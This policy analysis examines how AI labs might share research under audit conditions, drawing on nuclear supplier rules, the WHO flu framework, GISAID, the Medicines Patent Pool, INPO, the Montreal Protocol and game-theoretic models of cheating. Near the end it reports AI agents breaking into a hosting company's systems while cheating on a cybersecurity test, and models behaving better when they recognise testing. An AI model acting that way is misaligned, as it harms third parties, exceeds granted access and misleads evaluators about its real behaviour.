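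Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if the country itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article doesn't require it to return the technology it received as a member. The hypothetical pool is stricter, since its audits continue for two years after a lab leaves.

### How suppliers could refuse

The treaty gives countries a right to nuclear energy, but it doesn't oblige any supplier to sell them a reactor. American suppliers first need an agreement between the US government and the buyer's country, called a 123 agreement after the section of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act that governs it. According to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, all 123 agreements require peaceful use, IAEA inspection and physical protection of the material. The buyer also needs American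 consent before it enriches, reprocesses or passes on what it received.

Some buyers have accepted stricter conditions. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to make nuclear fuel, and Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reports that an agreement with Taiwan contained the same promise.

For a long time, a country could buy a reactor under inspection while running another that wasn't inspected. The United States closed this gap for its own exports in 1978 by requiring inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the buyer had built itself or bought elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries founded in the 1970s, adopted the same rule in 1992. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but its members control most of the market. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) counts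 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes and only 12 that make fuel for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belong to the group, as do all five main reactor exporters.

A supplier's refusal to sell has much less effect if another supplier will sell on easier terms. Some of the research Miller cites finds that competition between suppliers can lead them to keep lowering their export standards. Lab A would face this problem if a second lab found the same training method and offered it without asking for audits.

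### Breaches by India and North Korea

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised both countries that it would use them peacefully. It then used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in May 1974, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had never joined the NPT, so Article II didn't bind it, and its promises were worded loosely enough that it could deny breaking them.

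Canada soon cut off nuclear cooperation with India, while the United States kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station for several more years. The test also led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their restrictions made India's civilian programme slower and more expensive, but India kept its weapons programme and tested again in 1998. Ten years later the United States concluded a supply agreement with India. NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation Nonproliferation Reforms or Devil You Know* notes that the agreement required a special exemption from the group's rules. India could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. The suppliers had maintained their restrictions for decades, but they eventually lifted them for a large country whose friendship and business they wanted.

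North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and should have had an inspection agreement in force by 1987. It delayed until 1992, and by then, according to IAEA analysis, it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

When North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had already served nearly all of the notice period ten years earlier and did not have to give any more notice. The United Nations' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council that February for breaking its inspection agreement. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

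Suppliers had little to take away from North Korea. The Soviet Union agreed in 1985 to help it build a power reactor, but construction never began. An international consortium started building one in 2002, under a deal that had frozen North Korea's plutonium production, but stopped work the following year. A threat to withhold technology is weak against a country that has barely received any, just as Lab C would lose little by leaving a pool that had not yet given it anything.

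### Whether the bargain limited the number of nuclear powers

When governments were negotiating the NPT, some people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within twenty years, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Nine have them now, though in 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that at least 40 countries knew how to build them.

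Several countries have also given up weapons or stopped trying to build them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and Ukraine received fuel for its power reactors as part of the deal. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes under American pressure.

But the United States could threaten South Korea and Taiwan with the loss of its protection as well as reactor fuel, and both relied on that protection against a hostile neighbour. Japan and West Germany also had American protection, which gave them less reason to want a bomb. South Africa disarmed as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, but it had no power reactors, so suppliers could not threaten to cut off fuel for them.

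Several pressures acted at once, so it is hard to say which of them ended a particular programme. The treaty and the supplier rules very probably stopped or delayed some programmes, particularly in countries that depended on imports, but they can't account for the whole difference between 40 countries and nine. AI labs have no equivalent of an alliance guarantee, so a pool would have to rely much more on the value of what it shared.

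### Whether civilian help spread weapons

The bargain may even have helped some countries to build weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

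His explanation is that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and easier, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to start one. The relationship could partly run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help as cover.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published a set of replies to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*. In separate work, Kroenig had linked the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, namely enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If most of the danger comes from these, suppliers could share much other nuclear technology fairly safely.

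Miller disputes the link between nuclear power and weapons more directly. He compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes in each year from 1954 to 2000, and then looked at which weapons programmes succeeded.

| Measure | With nuclear power | Without nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
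| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The first two rows point in opposite directions, and neither difference is statistically significant. They describe only about 15 decisions to start a weapons programme, so one or two unusual countries can change the result. Even when Miller counted reactors under construction, the effect shrank after he adjusted for wealth and industry. Countries with nuclear power then had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, which could easily be chance, while industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. The last row treats North Korea as a country without a nuclear power programme. If North Korea is counted as having one, the success rates become 50% and about 29%.

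Miller thinks that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch a power programme's reactors and question its suppliers, and sanctions could cut off its fuel. A government that wants to avoid attention may do better without a power programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and expected that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to build a bomb. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

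Fuhrmann and Miller could both be largely right because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for training and research. More than 20 countries in his data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller excludes research reactors, although India got the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from one. Knowledge and small reactors may well help a country towards a bomb, while a large power station keeps it dependent on foreign suppliers.

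A training method is closer to the help that worries Fuhrmann. Once Lab B's engineers understood it, they could use it without depending on the lab that shared it.

Suppliers didn't always choose the safest recipients either. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) finds that they gave civilian nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons, with very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided them. Lab A might likewise favour a useful business partner over a more careful lab.

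### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Governments have also shared technology for keeping nuclear weapons safe. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a weapon. The United States had a selfish reason to want such locks on Soviet weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. Better locks might make a rival more willing to keep its weapons ready for use, but that is a smaller worry than a weapon being stolen or going off by accident.

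Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States shared such technology with some countries and withheld it from others. He compares four cases:

- It shared basic safety and security technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963.
- It withheld complex technology from China between 1990 and 1999.
- It shared complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007.
- It withheld complex technology from Pakistan between 2001 and 2011.

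The early locks were simple enough that American officials could explain the idea without revealing how their warheads worked. Soviet engineers could then design their own. More advanced devices are part of the warhead, so an engineer who explains how to fit one may give away details of the weapon. Much of the necessary skill is also tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down. Ding argues that scientists can pass it on safely only if they have worked together long enough to trust one another and to know which subjects to avoid.

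American and Russian weapons scientists had a history of working together. They measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and their laboratories worked together closely after the Soviet Union collapsed. American contacts with Chinese weapons laboratories were newer and ended amid accusations of spying in 1999. The United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons after 2001, but American and Pakistani weapons scientists had no comparable history.

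Politics could explain some of this pattern. The United States and Russia were on unusually good terms in 1994, and the NPT forbids the United States to help Pakistan make nuclear weapons, which made sharing advanced locks legally awkward. Four cases can't fully separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of trust between governments. But the first case supports Ding, because the United States shared the simple locks around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when its relations with the Soviet Union were very poor.

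Ding's distinction is useful for AI safety research. Lab A could send its rival, Lab B, a few pages explaining how to run a simple test for dangerous behaviour. But a method for detecting deception might depend on how Lab A builds its models, so helping Lab B use it could reveal part of how Lab A trains them. AI labs have some advantage here over Cold War weapons laboratories, since many of their researchers have worked together and already read one another's papers.

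Trust of this kind may be much scarcer between American and Chinese labs. In July 2026 experts from the two countries met near Beijing to discuss nuclear security, but NTI (2026), which helped organise the meeting, says strategic competition has derailed official cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to argue that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. It also warns that technical help with safety might advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that risk management and incident reporting may be safer subjects.

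### Who goes first

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would keep its bombs, and much of its knowledge of how to make them, until the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan, under which countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks before working out the controls.

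Each plan would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

A better sequence might not have produced an agreement. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) considers the failure overdetermined, because the two countries had conflicting interests around the world and had increasingly distrusted each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement. The Soviet Union also had its own bomb project, which it sped up after Hiroshima, and it tested a bomb in 1949. Its position was like that of Lab C, which expects to make the discovery anyway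 and so doesn't want auditors in the building.

The invented pool reduces this problem by releasing the research in stages, as each lab passes its security test and first audit.

### From reactors to training methods

AI labs could copy the rule that inspection covers all of a recipient's facilities. If Lab A shared a training method with Lab B and auditors could examine only the models trained with it, Lab B could build its riskiest model some other way. Labs that share research could also agree on minimum terms, as nuclear suppliers do, so that a lab refused by one member couldn't go to another.

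A pool would probably find it harder to get labs to accept limits on AI itself than it was to get countries to accept limits on nuclear weapons. Many countries did not much want a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add less to a country's security once it can reliably strike back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being valuable. AI is also already a major commercial technology, developed mostly by private companies, so a lab that accepts a limit may be giving up its main business.

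A more serious difference is that nuclear material is physical, whereas nobody can weigh a training method or tell from a shipping record who has it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh and seal it. A power reactor also needs fresh fuel every year or two, which gives suppliers a regular chance to withhold it.

Even a secret method may not stay exclusive for long. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* raises the possibility that other countries would develop laser enrichment of uranium from scratch even if the company that had a process for it kept that process secret. Those countries would still need uranium and an enrichment plant, whereas Lab B would already have the computers to use Lab A's method. If Lab B turned its auditors away after learning the method, it could start its next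 training run without anything more from Lab A.

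## How has conditional sharing worked in medicine, industry and environmental treaties?

Lab A can't take back a method once Lab B has learned it. The same problem arises with genetic data, medicines and lessons from accidents. Governments, companies and scientists have attached conditions to sharing all of these, and their arrangements differ in who checks the conditions and what a party loses by breaking them.

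### Flu samples in return for vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples of new flu viruses, which national laboratories send through a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. For decades the laboratories asked for little in return. In early 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries hardest hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending its samples. An Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford it.

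Indonesia's refusal made everyone less safe, including Indonesians, because foreign scientists could no longer properly track how the virus was changing there. But it worked as a threat, since richer countries wanted the samples for their own protection. After four years of negotiation, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. So withholding safety information can give more leverage than Lab A would get from its method for detecting deception, at least when the other side badly wants the information.

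Under the framework, a company that wants samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential must sign a contract with the WHO. The standard contract requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to accept at least two of six duties. The company can, for example, donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The WHO can negotiate each percentage between 5% and 20%. A maker of diagnostic tests must accept one duty, while a university only has to consider contributing.

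A similar menu would let a small AI developer choose duties it could afford. The menu would work less well for audits, because audits protect outsiders only if the riskiest developers can't choose a different duty instead.

Companies that grant licences must report on them regularly, but the WHO has little else to check until a pandemic starts. Recipients may normally pass samples only to others that have signed with the WHO. Disputes go to binding arbitration, and the standard contract leaves each company to negotiate its own termination terms.

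WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed contracts that secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production and 250,000 diagnostic kits. AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026) puts the vaccine share at more than 900 million doses, but counts only 19 contracts with makers of pandemic products. Eight of those 19 were signed in 2025, so the WHO took more than a decade to sign many of the most important companies.

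Manufacturers that use the flu network also pay the WHO a yearly contribution. They have paid $350 million so far, which has supported 86 countries. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the PIP Framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health. She has a stake in the framework because she runs its secretariat, but it is hard to name another such system.

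Companies have not yet had to deliver the vaccine they promised, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. The contracts bind companies, but a government could still stop a factory on its territory from exporting. In 2021, India halted most exports of COVID-19 vaccine. Lab A would get better evidence of compliance than the WHO has, because Lab A's auditors could test Lab B's models every six months.

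A more serious difference from AI is that the contract covers physical samples, while a training method is much more like a virus's genetic sequence, which is only information. A company that can make a vaccine from the sequence may never need a sample. In 2019 the WHO's members extended the contract to some indirect uses of samples, as WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2022) explains, but the change didn't make sequences count as samples.

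### The unfinished pandemic annex

Countries are now trying to write terms that cover sequences as well as samples, and pathogens other than flu. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left these terms to an annex, which they must finish before they can sign the agreement.

Countries disagree mainly about when users' duties should begin. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries, many of them African, submitted draft contracts that would bind users from the moment they got access. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that full duties at the earliest stage of research could slow it down, burden small companies and lead some users to bypass the system.

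Some developed countries also want anonymous access to pathogen sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Nobody would then know which companies had used a sequence and owed something for it.

On 13 November 2026, negotiators finished a ninth round of talks on the WHO pandemic agreement without an agreed text. They plan three more sessions between January and March and still hope to finish by May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

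Labs A and B would also have to decide whether audits start when Lab B receives the method or when it sells a model trained with it. Lab A's argument for starting early is stronger, because a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone sells it. Even so, the delay over the annex suggests that Lab A shouldn't leave this question until after the main deal.

### Genetic data for registered users

GISAID, a database of virus sequences that opened in 2008, is free to anyone who identifies themselves and accepts its terms. Its access agreement for flu data (GISAID, 2011) requires users to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, make their best efforts to collaborate with them, and share the data only with other registered users.

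Under these terms, owners seem to have shared data they would otherwise have withheld. UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* recounts that in 2013 China published sequences of H7N9 bird flu on GISAID the day it told the WHO about three human infections. GISAID claims that the average country shares about 90% of its COVID-19 virus sequences only through GISAID. Habit may explain some of that, but countries could have used fully open databases the whole time. Lab A might similarly share more if it could set conditions than if it could only publish or keep its work secret.

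GISAID audits its users itself. Any breach of the access agreement automatically ends a user's rights, and GISAID can also suspend access without notice or end the agreement with 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Losing access is a strong penalty because people tracking an epidemic keep needing new sequences.

The penalty has also caused most of GISAID's trouble. A dozen scientists told Science about unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters (*Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration*, 2021). In March 2023 GISAID suspended a group of researchers after complaints about how they had used certain data (GISAID, 2023). They had been using sequences from Chinese scientists to study the origin of the pandemic. GISAID restored their access about a day later as a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report*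 (2025).

The latest dispute concerns data feeds, the automatic updates that GISAID gave to a few developers of public tracking tools. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives reasons for ending four feeds and says the recipients kept their ordinary access. GISAID accuses one biologist of sharing login details and one developer of letting anonymous users download data on more than 17 million viruses. If the accusations are true, both acts were clear breaches.

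GISAID gives a much weaker reason for ending its feed to Nextstrain, a widely used tool for tracking how viruses evolve. It says that people had mostly stopped downloading the regional data packages that Nextstrain's developer produced. Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, reply that the packages were only a by-product of the arrangement. Their feed has had no updates since 1 October 2025, and they now rely on open databases for new data.

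Outsiders have difficulty settling such disputes. GISAID's Compliance Board, whose members include a former head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, upheld one of the four decisions on appeal, but the board is part of GISAID. Users can go to arbitration in Germany, but this is slow when a virus is spreading. The German agriculture ministry hosted the database for 11 years until GISAID moved it to an undeclared host in 2021, according to *The ‘invented persona’ behind a key pandemic database*. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) therefore argues that the WHO should run its own database.

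Checking whether someone has credited a contributor or reshared data is easier than checking whether an AI model is safe, and most of GISAID's contributors aren't selling competing products. Even so, GISAID's users came to distrust the organization that judged them. Lab B would have even more reason for distrust if its competitor, Lab A, could decide alone that Lab B had broken the rules.

### Licences for generic medicines

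The Medicines Patent Pool gets permission from companies that own drug patents to license generic manufacturers, which can then sell cheap versions in an agreed list of mostly poorer countries. Unitaid, a global health agency, set up the Pool in 2010. It now works on HIV, hepatitis C, tuberculosis, non-communicable diseases and COVID-19 (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025).

Manufacturers must meet quality standards, which generally means getting approval from a strict national regulator or from the WHO's prequalification programme, which assesses medicines for international buyers. The Pool therefore doesn't have to test tablets itself. A manufacturer that breaks the terms can lose its licence, and the patent owner can then sue it wherever the patent is valid. The manufacturer would also lose large customers such as the Global Fund, which buys HIV drugs for poorer countries and insists on approved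 products.

The Pool's best-known licence covers dolutegravir, an HIV drug that ViiV Healthcare owns. By the end of 2023 more than 20 million people were taking generic treatments that contained it, and a year's supply of the usual combination cost less than $50. Some of this would probably have happened without the Pool, since other drug companies have licensed generic manufacturers directly. But the economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang compared drugs and countries in 2022 and found that the Pool had substantially increased the supply of generics.

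The main difference from AI is that ViiV could keep its most profitable markets and gave up little by letting Indian manufacturers supply countries where few patients could pay its prices. Labs A and B sell to the same customers, often over the internet, so Lab A has no distant market it could safely give to Lab B.

The Medicines Patent Pool has had less help from technology owners who feared competition. In 2021 it and the WHO started a programme to spread the technology behind mRNA vaccines, which give the body genetic instructions for making part of a virus. Moderna and Pfizer declined to share their know-how. Afrigen, a South African company, then made its own small-scale version of Moderna's vaccine from published information. By October 2025 the Pool counted 16 manufacturers on four continents in the programme. Refusing to share may only delay a leader's competitors, though Afrigen's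 vaccine came too late to help in the pandemic.

### Inspections among nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year because they feared another accident anywhere could close all their plants.

Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) share reports of faults and near misses, along with ways of preventing them. In return, each member must report its own problems and let INPO inspect its plants about every two years. The inspection teams include engineers from other operators, who know how a control room should be run. INPO rates each plant from 1 to 5. It keeps its reports confidential, which makes operators more candid but also prevents the public from checking much of its work.

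A poor rating embarrasses a chief executive, because the heads of the other companies hear about it. It also costs money, because the operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that uses the ratings in setting premiums. The insurer requires INPO membership, and federal rules require operators to insure their plants against accidental damage, so losing this cover could stop a reactor from running.

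INPO can therefore punish a plant for carelessness and still share lessons from accidents with it. A pool of AI labs could likewise keep sending warnings to a lab it is punishing.

American reactors have run much better since 1980:

| Measure, average US reactor | About 1980 | Since the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output produced | Under 60% | About 90% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns a year | About 7 | Fewer than 1 |

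INPO was only partly responsible for the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules. Several poor plants closed, and some improvement came in the late 1990s and 2000s as specialised companies bought reactors from local utilities. INPO has also missed serious problems in its ratings. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

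The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence of what INPO could do by itself. Joseph Rees recounts in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's managers were to blame, and its top two executives soon left. The company took INPO's advice seriously only after the regulator had closed the plant.

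The operators also had less reason to compete than AI labs do. In 1979 most were regional monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices, so helping a plant in another state did not put them at a competitive disadvantage. AI labs would give up more by sharing useful methods, although a disaster at one lab could well bring restrictions on all of them. INPO is therefore a better model for sharing warnings and audit results than for sharing training methods.

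### Help with protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and didn't want to pay for replacements. China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals and helps with the technology. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion.

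Recipients must phase out the chemicals on a schedule, which gave developing countries about ten extra years for CFCs. Every country reports its own production and consumption each year, and a committee of member governments examines non-compliance. For larger projects, the fund pays in instalments after independent auditors confirm the cuts, much as the invented pool would release its code after an audit.

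The treaty also gave countries a reason to join, because members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries that hadn't. Members that break the rules usually get help first, but can lose funding and trading rights.

Governments used both penalties and aid after Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline for phasing out CFCs. They restricted its exports of the chemicals, and international donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. The combination seems sensible, since a country that can't afford to comply won't do so just because others penalize it.

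Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Conditions were fairly favourable, though. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and DuPont, the largest, came to support limits before the treaty existed because it expected to sell the replacements.

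Self-reporting has missed at least one large breach. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Scientists later used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again within about two years.

AI labs couldn't rely on members' own reports as much as governments in an environmental treaty do, because sampling the air can't reveal a secret training run. Labs would also find it harder to replace what they gave up. A refrigerator works about as well with a safer chemical, but there may be no equally profitable substitute for a more capable model. Labs also can't close borders to a product, as governments can.

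### Where the conditions held

| Arrangement | Who checks | Main penalty | Did the conditions hold? | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO flu framework | WHO | Arbitration | Companies paid, but nobody has tested their vaccine promises | Weak |
| GISAID | GISAID | Loss of access | Apparently for most users, but with bitter disputes | Weak |
| Medicines Patent Pool | Drug regulators | Loss of licence and customers | Largely | Strong: regulators and courts |
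| INPO | Other operators' engineers and INPO staff | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | Mostly, with serious lapses | Strong: the NRC |
| Montreal Protocol | Governments, auditors and independent scientists | Loss of funding and trade | Largely, with some breaches | Strong: governments and their customs officers |

The conditions held best where a regulator or government could act against anyone who broke them, even if it didn't run the arrangement itself. The NRC, for example, left most of the detailed advice to INPO, and drug regulators don't negotiate the Pool's licences.

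Five cases can't prove that the successful arrangements worked because of outside authority. Those arrangements also had easier problems, since generic manufacturers stayed out of the owners' best markets, nuclear operators hardly competed, and CFCs had good replacements. GISAID shows that a private organization can enforce its terms quickly when users need a steady supply of something it controls. But Peach Bottom is stronger evidence that outside authority mattered, because INPO's advice was much the same before and after the NRC closed the plant.

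AI labs have few of these advantages. They compete for the same customers, and the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning has no announced enforcement powers. If labs formed a pool under these conditions, it would probably work more like GISAID than INPO, in that members could impose penalties quickly but might not trust one another to impose them fairly.

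## Could breaches be detected and punished?

Leaders and followers in the hypothetical pool would be tempted to cheat in different ways. A follower such as Lab B might use the shared method but neglect its safety duties, while a leader such as Lab A might share its minor discoveries and hide its best ones.

### Why cheating is hard to see

Neglect is hard for outsiders to detect because most safety work happens inside the lab. A lab could run every required test but do it badly. Tests of a finished model can also miss earlier problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.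 A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

A hidden discovery is even harder to detect, because nobody outside Lab A knows it exists. Lab B might notice that Lab A's models were improving faster than the shared methods could explain, but more chips or better data could also be the cause. To confirm a breach, an auditor would have to compare what Lab A shared with the code behind its largest training runs. Even then, Lab A could say that a method was not yet ready to share.

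If an auditor found that Lab A had hidden a method, an arbitrator could still order the lab to share it. Lab B can't return a method it has learned, so the main penalty if it breaks the agreement is losing access to later discoveries.

### When cheating pays

Suppose Lab B would gain G by cheating for a year. There is a chance p that the others catch it, and it then loses all future sharing, which is worth V to it today. Cheating doesn't pay if

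G < p × V

In a made-up example, neglecting its safety duties saves Lab B $60 million in testing and earns it $90 million from an earlier release, so G is $150 million. Membership is worth $200 million a year to Lab B after the cost of those duties. Lab B values money next year at 80% of money now, money the year after at 64%, and so on, so V is $200 million × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …), or $800 million. Lab B does better by staying honest if its chance of being caught is above 150/800, or about 19%.

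A good auditor would probably catch serious neglect more often than that. But the calculation assumes that the pool lasts forever. If there is a 20% chance each year that some lab makes a decisive discovery, after which sharing is worth nothing, Lab B values next year's sharing at only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its full value.

| Yearly chance that the race ends | Value of future sharing | Chance of detection needed |
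|---|---|---|
| 0% | $800 million | 19% |
| 20% | $356 million | 42% |
| 40% | $185 million | 81% |
| 60% | $94 million | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, Lab B would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. In practice the problem could be worse, because the gain from cheating would also grow if a few months' lead could decide the race. The threat of exclusion is therefore likely to be weakest when the models are most dangerous.

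Expulsion is also a weak threat against the leader. Suppose the followers' research and fees are worth only $50 million a year to Lab A. Even if the pool lasted forever, Lab A would lose only $200 million by being expelled. If hiding a method were worth $150 million, the others would need a 75% chance of finding it to deter Lab A, which seems unrealistic. A pool would need to give Lab A more to lose, such as by paying it larger licence fees or requiring a deposit.

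These calculations leave out reputation. A lab caught cheating might lose customers and researchers as well as access to shared research, which would make honesty more attractive. That effect is hard to quantify, and a lab about to win might not care about its reputation.

### How long a breach stays hidden

Even if a breach is certain to be detected, detection may come too late to deter it. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, restraint fails if new models stay hidden from rivals for too long. Restraint can survive delays up to the point where a firm would gain as much by racing in secret as by keeping to the safe pace. If the risk is high enough, firms can hold back however long the delay is.

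An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 49% and cuts its rival's by 26%. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, the firms discount the future at 20% a year, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI models are ahead of safety knowledge. With these values, the model gives the following limits.

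| Yearly risk of disaster when models are ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 7% | 11 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

Fudenberg and Koh find that, at a risk of 6%, firms could not sustain restraint if they kept their models private for six months, but could if an evaluator told each firm about the other's progress after three months. They also find that racing remains possible however long the delay, so earlier information does not guarantee restraint.

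A pool that audited its members at fixed intervals would have a similar problem. If audits came twice a year, Lab B could neglect its duties for nearly six months after one audit and start complying again before the next. Surprise visits would help, and an evaluator based permanently at the lab would help more.

### Punishments agreed in advance

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can choose whether to promise safety and accept punishment for breaking the promise. Pairs of developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. In the main example, a developer that skips safety precautions avoids their cost and moves 1.5 times as fast, but may lose everything in a disaster.

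At that speed, cutting corners is better for the players as a group if the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, players choose safety out of self-interest. Between 33% and 78%, they tend to cut corners even though the group would do better if everyone were careful.

In one model, two players can agree before a race to be safe. If one breaks the agreement, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Players who openly refuse to promise anything are not punished, but careful players stop taking precautions against them. Players copy whichever strategies have been doing well.

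Han and colleagues find that these agreements make players safer in the middle range than punishment without prior agreement does. Under the agreements, players also aren't punished for useful risk-taking when the danger is low. But players who break their promise can survive if punishing them is inefficient, for instance if it slows the punisher as much as the cheater.

Exclusion from a pool could be an efficient punishment by this standard, because it would slow Lab B and do Lab A little harm unless Lab A relied on Lab B's discoveries. The result is less encouraging about detection, because players in the model always see a breach and can punish it in the next round. Copying successful strategies also makes more sense in the model's population of 100 than among a handful of labs.

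### What embedded evaluators can see

The most promising check on neglect is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Anthropic acted within about a month. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. This access goes further than METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, which relied partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff.

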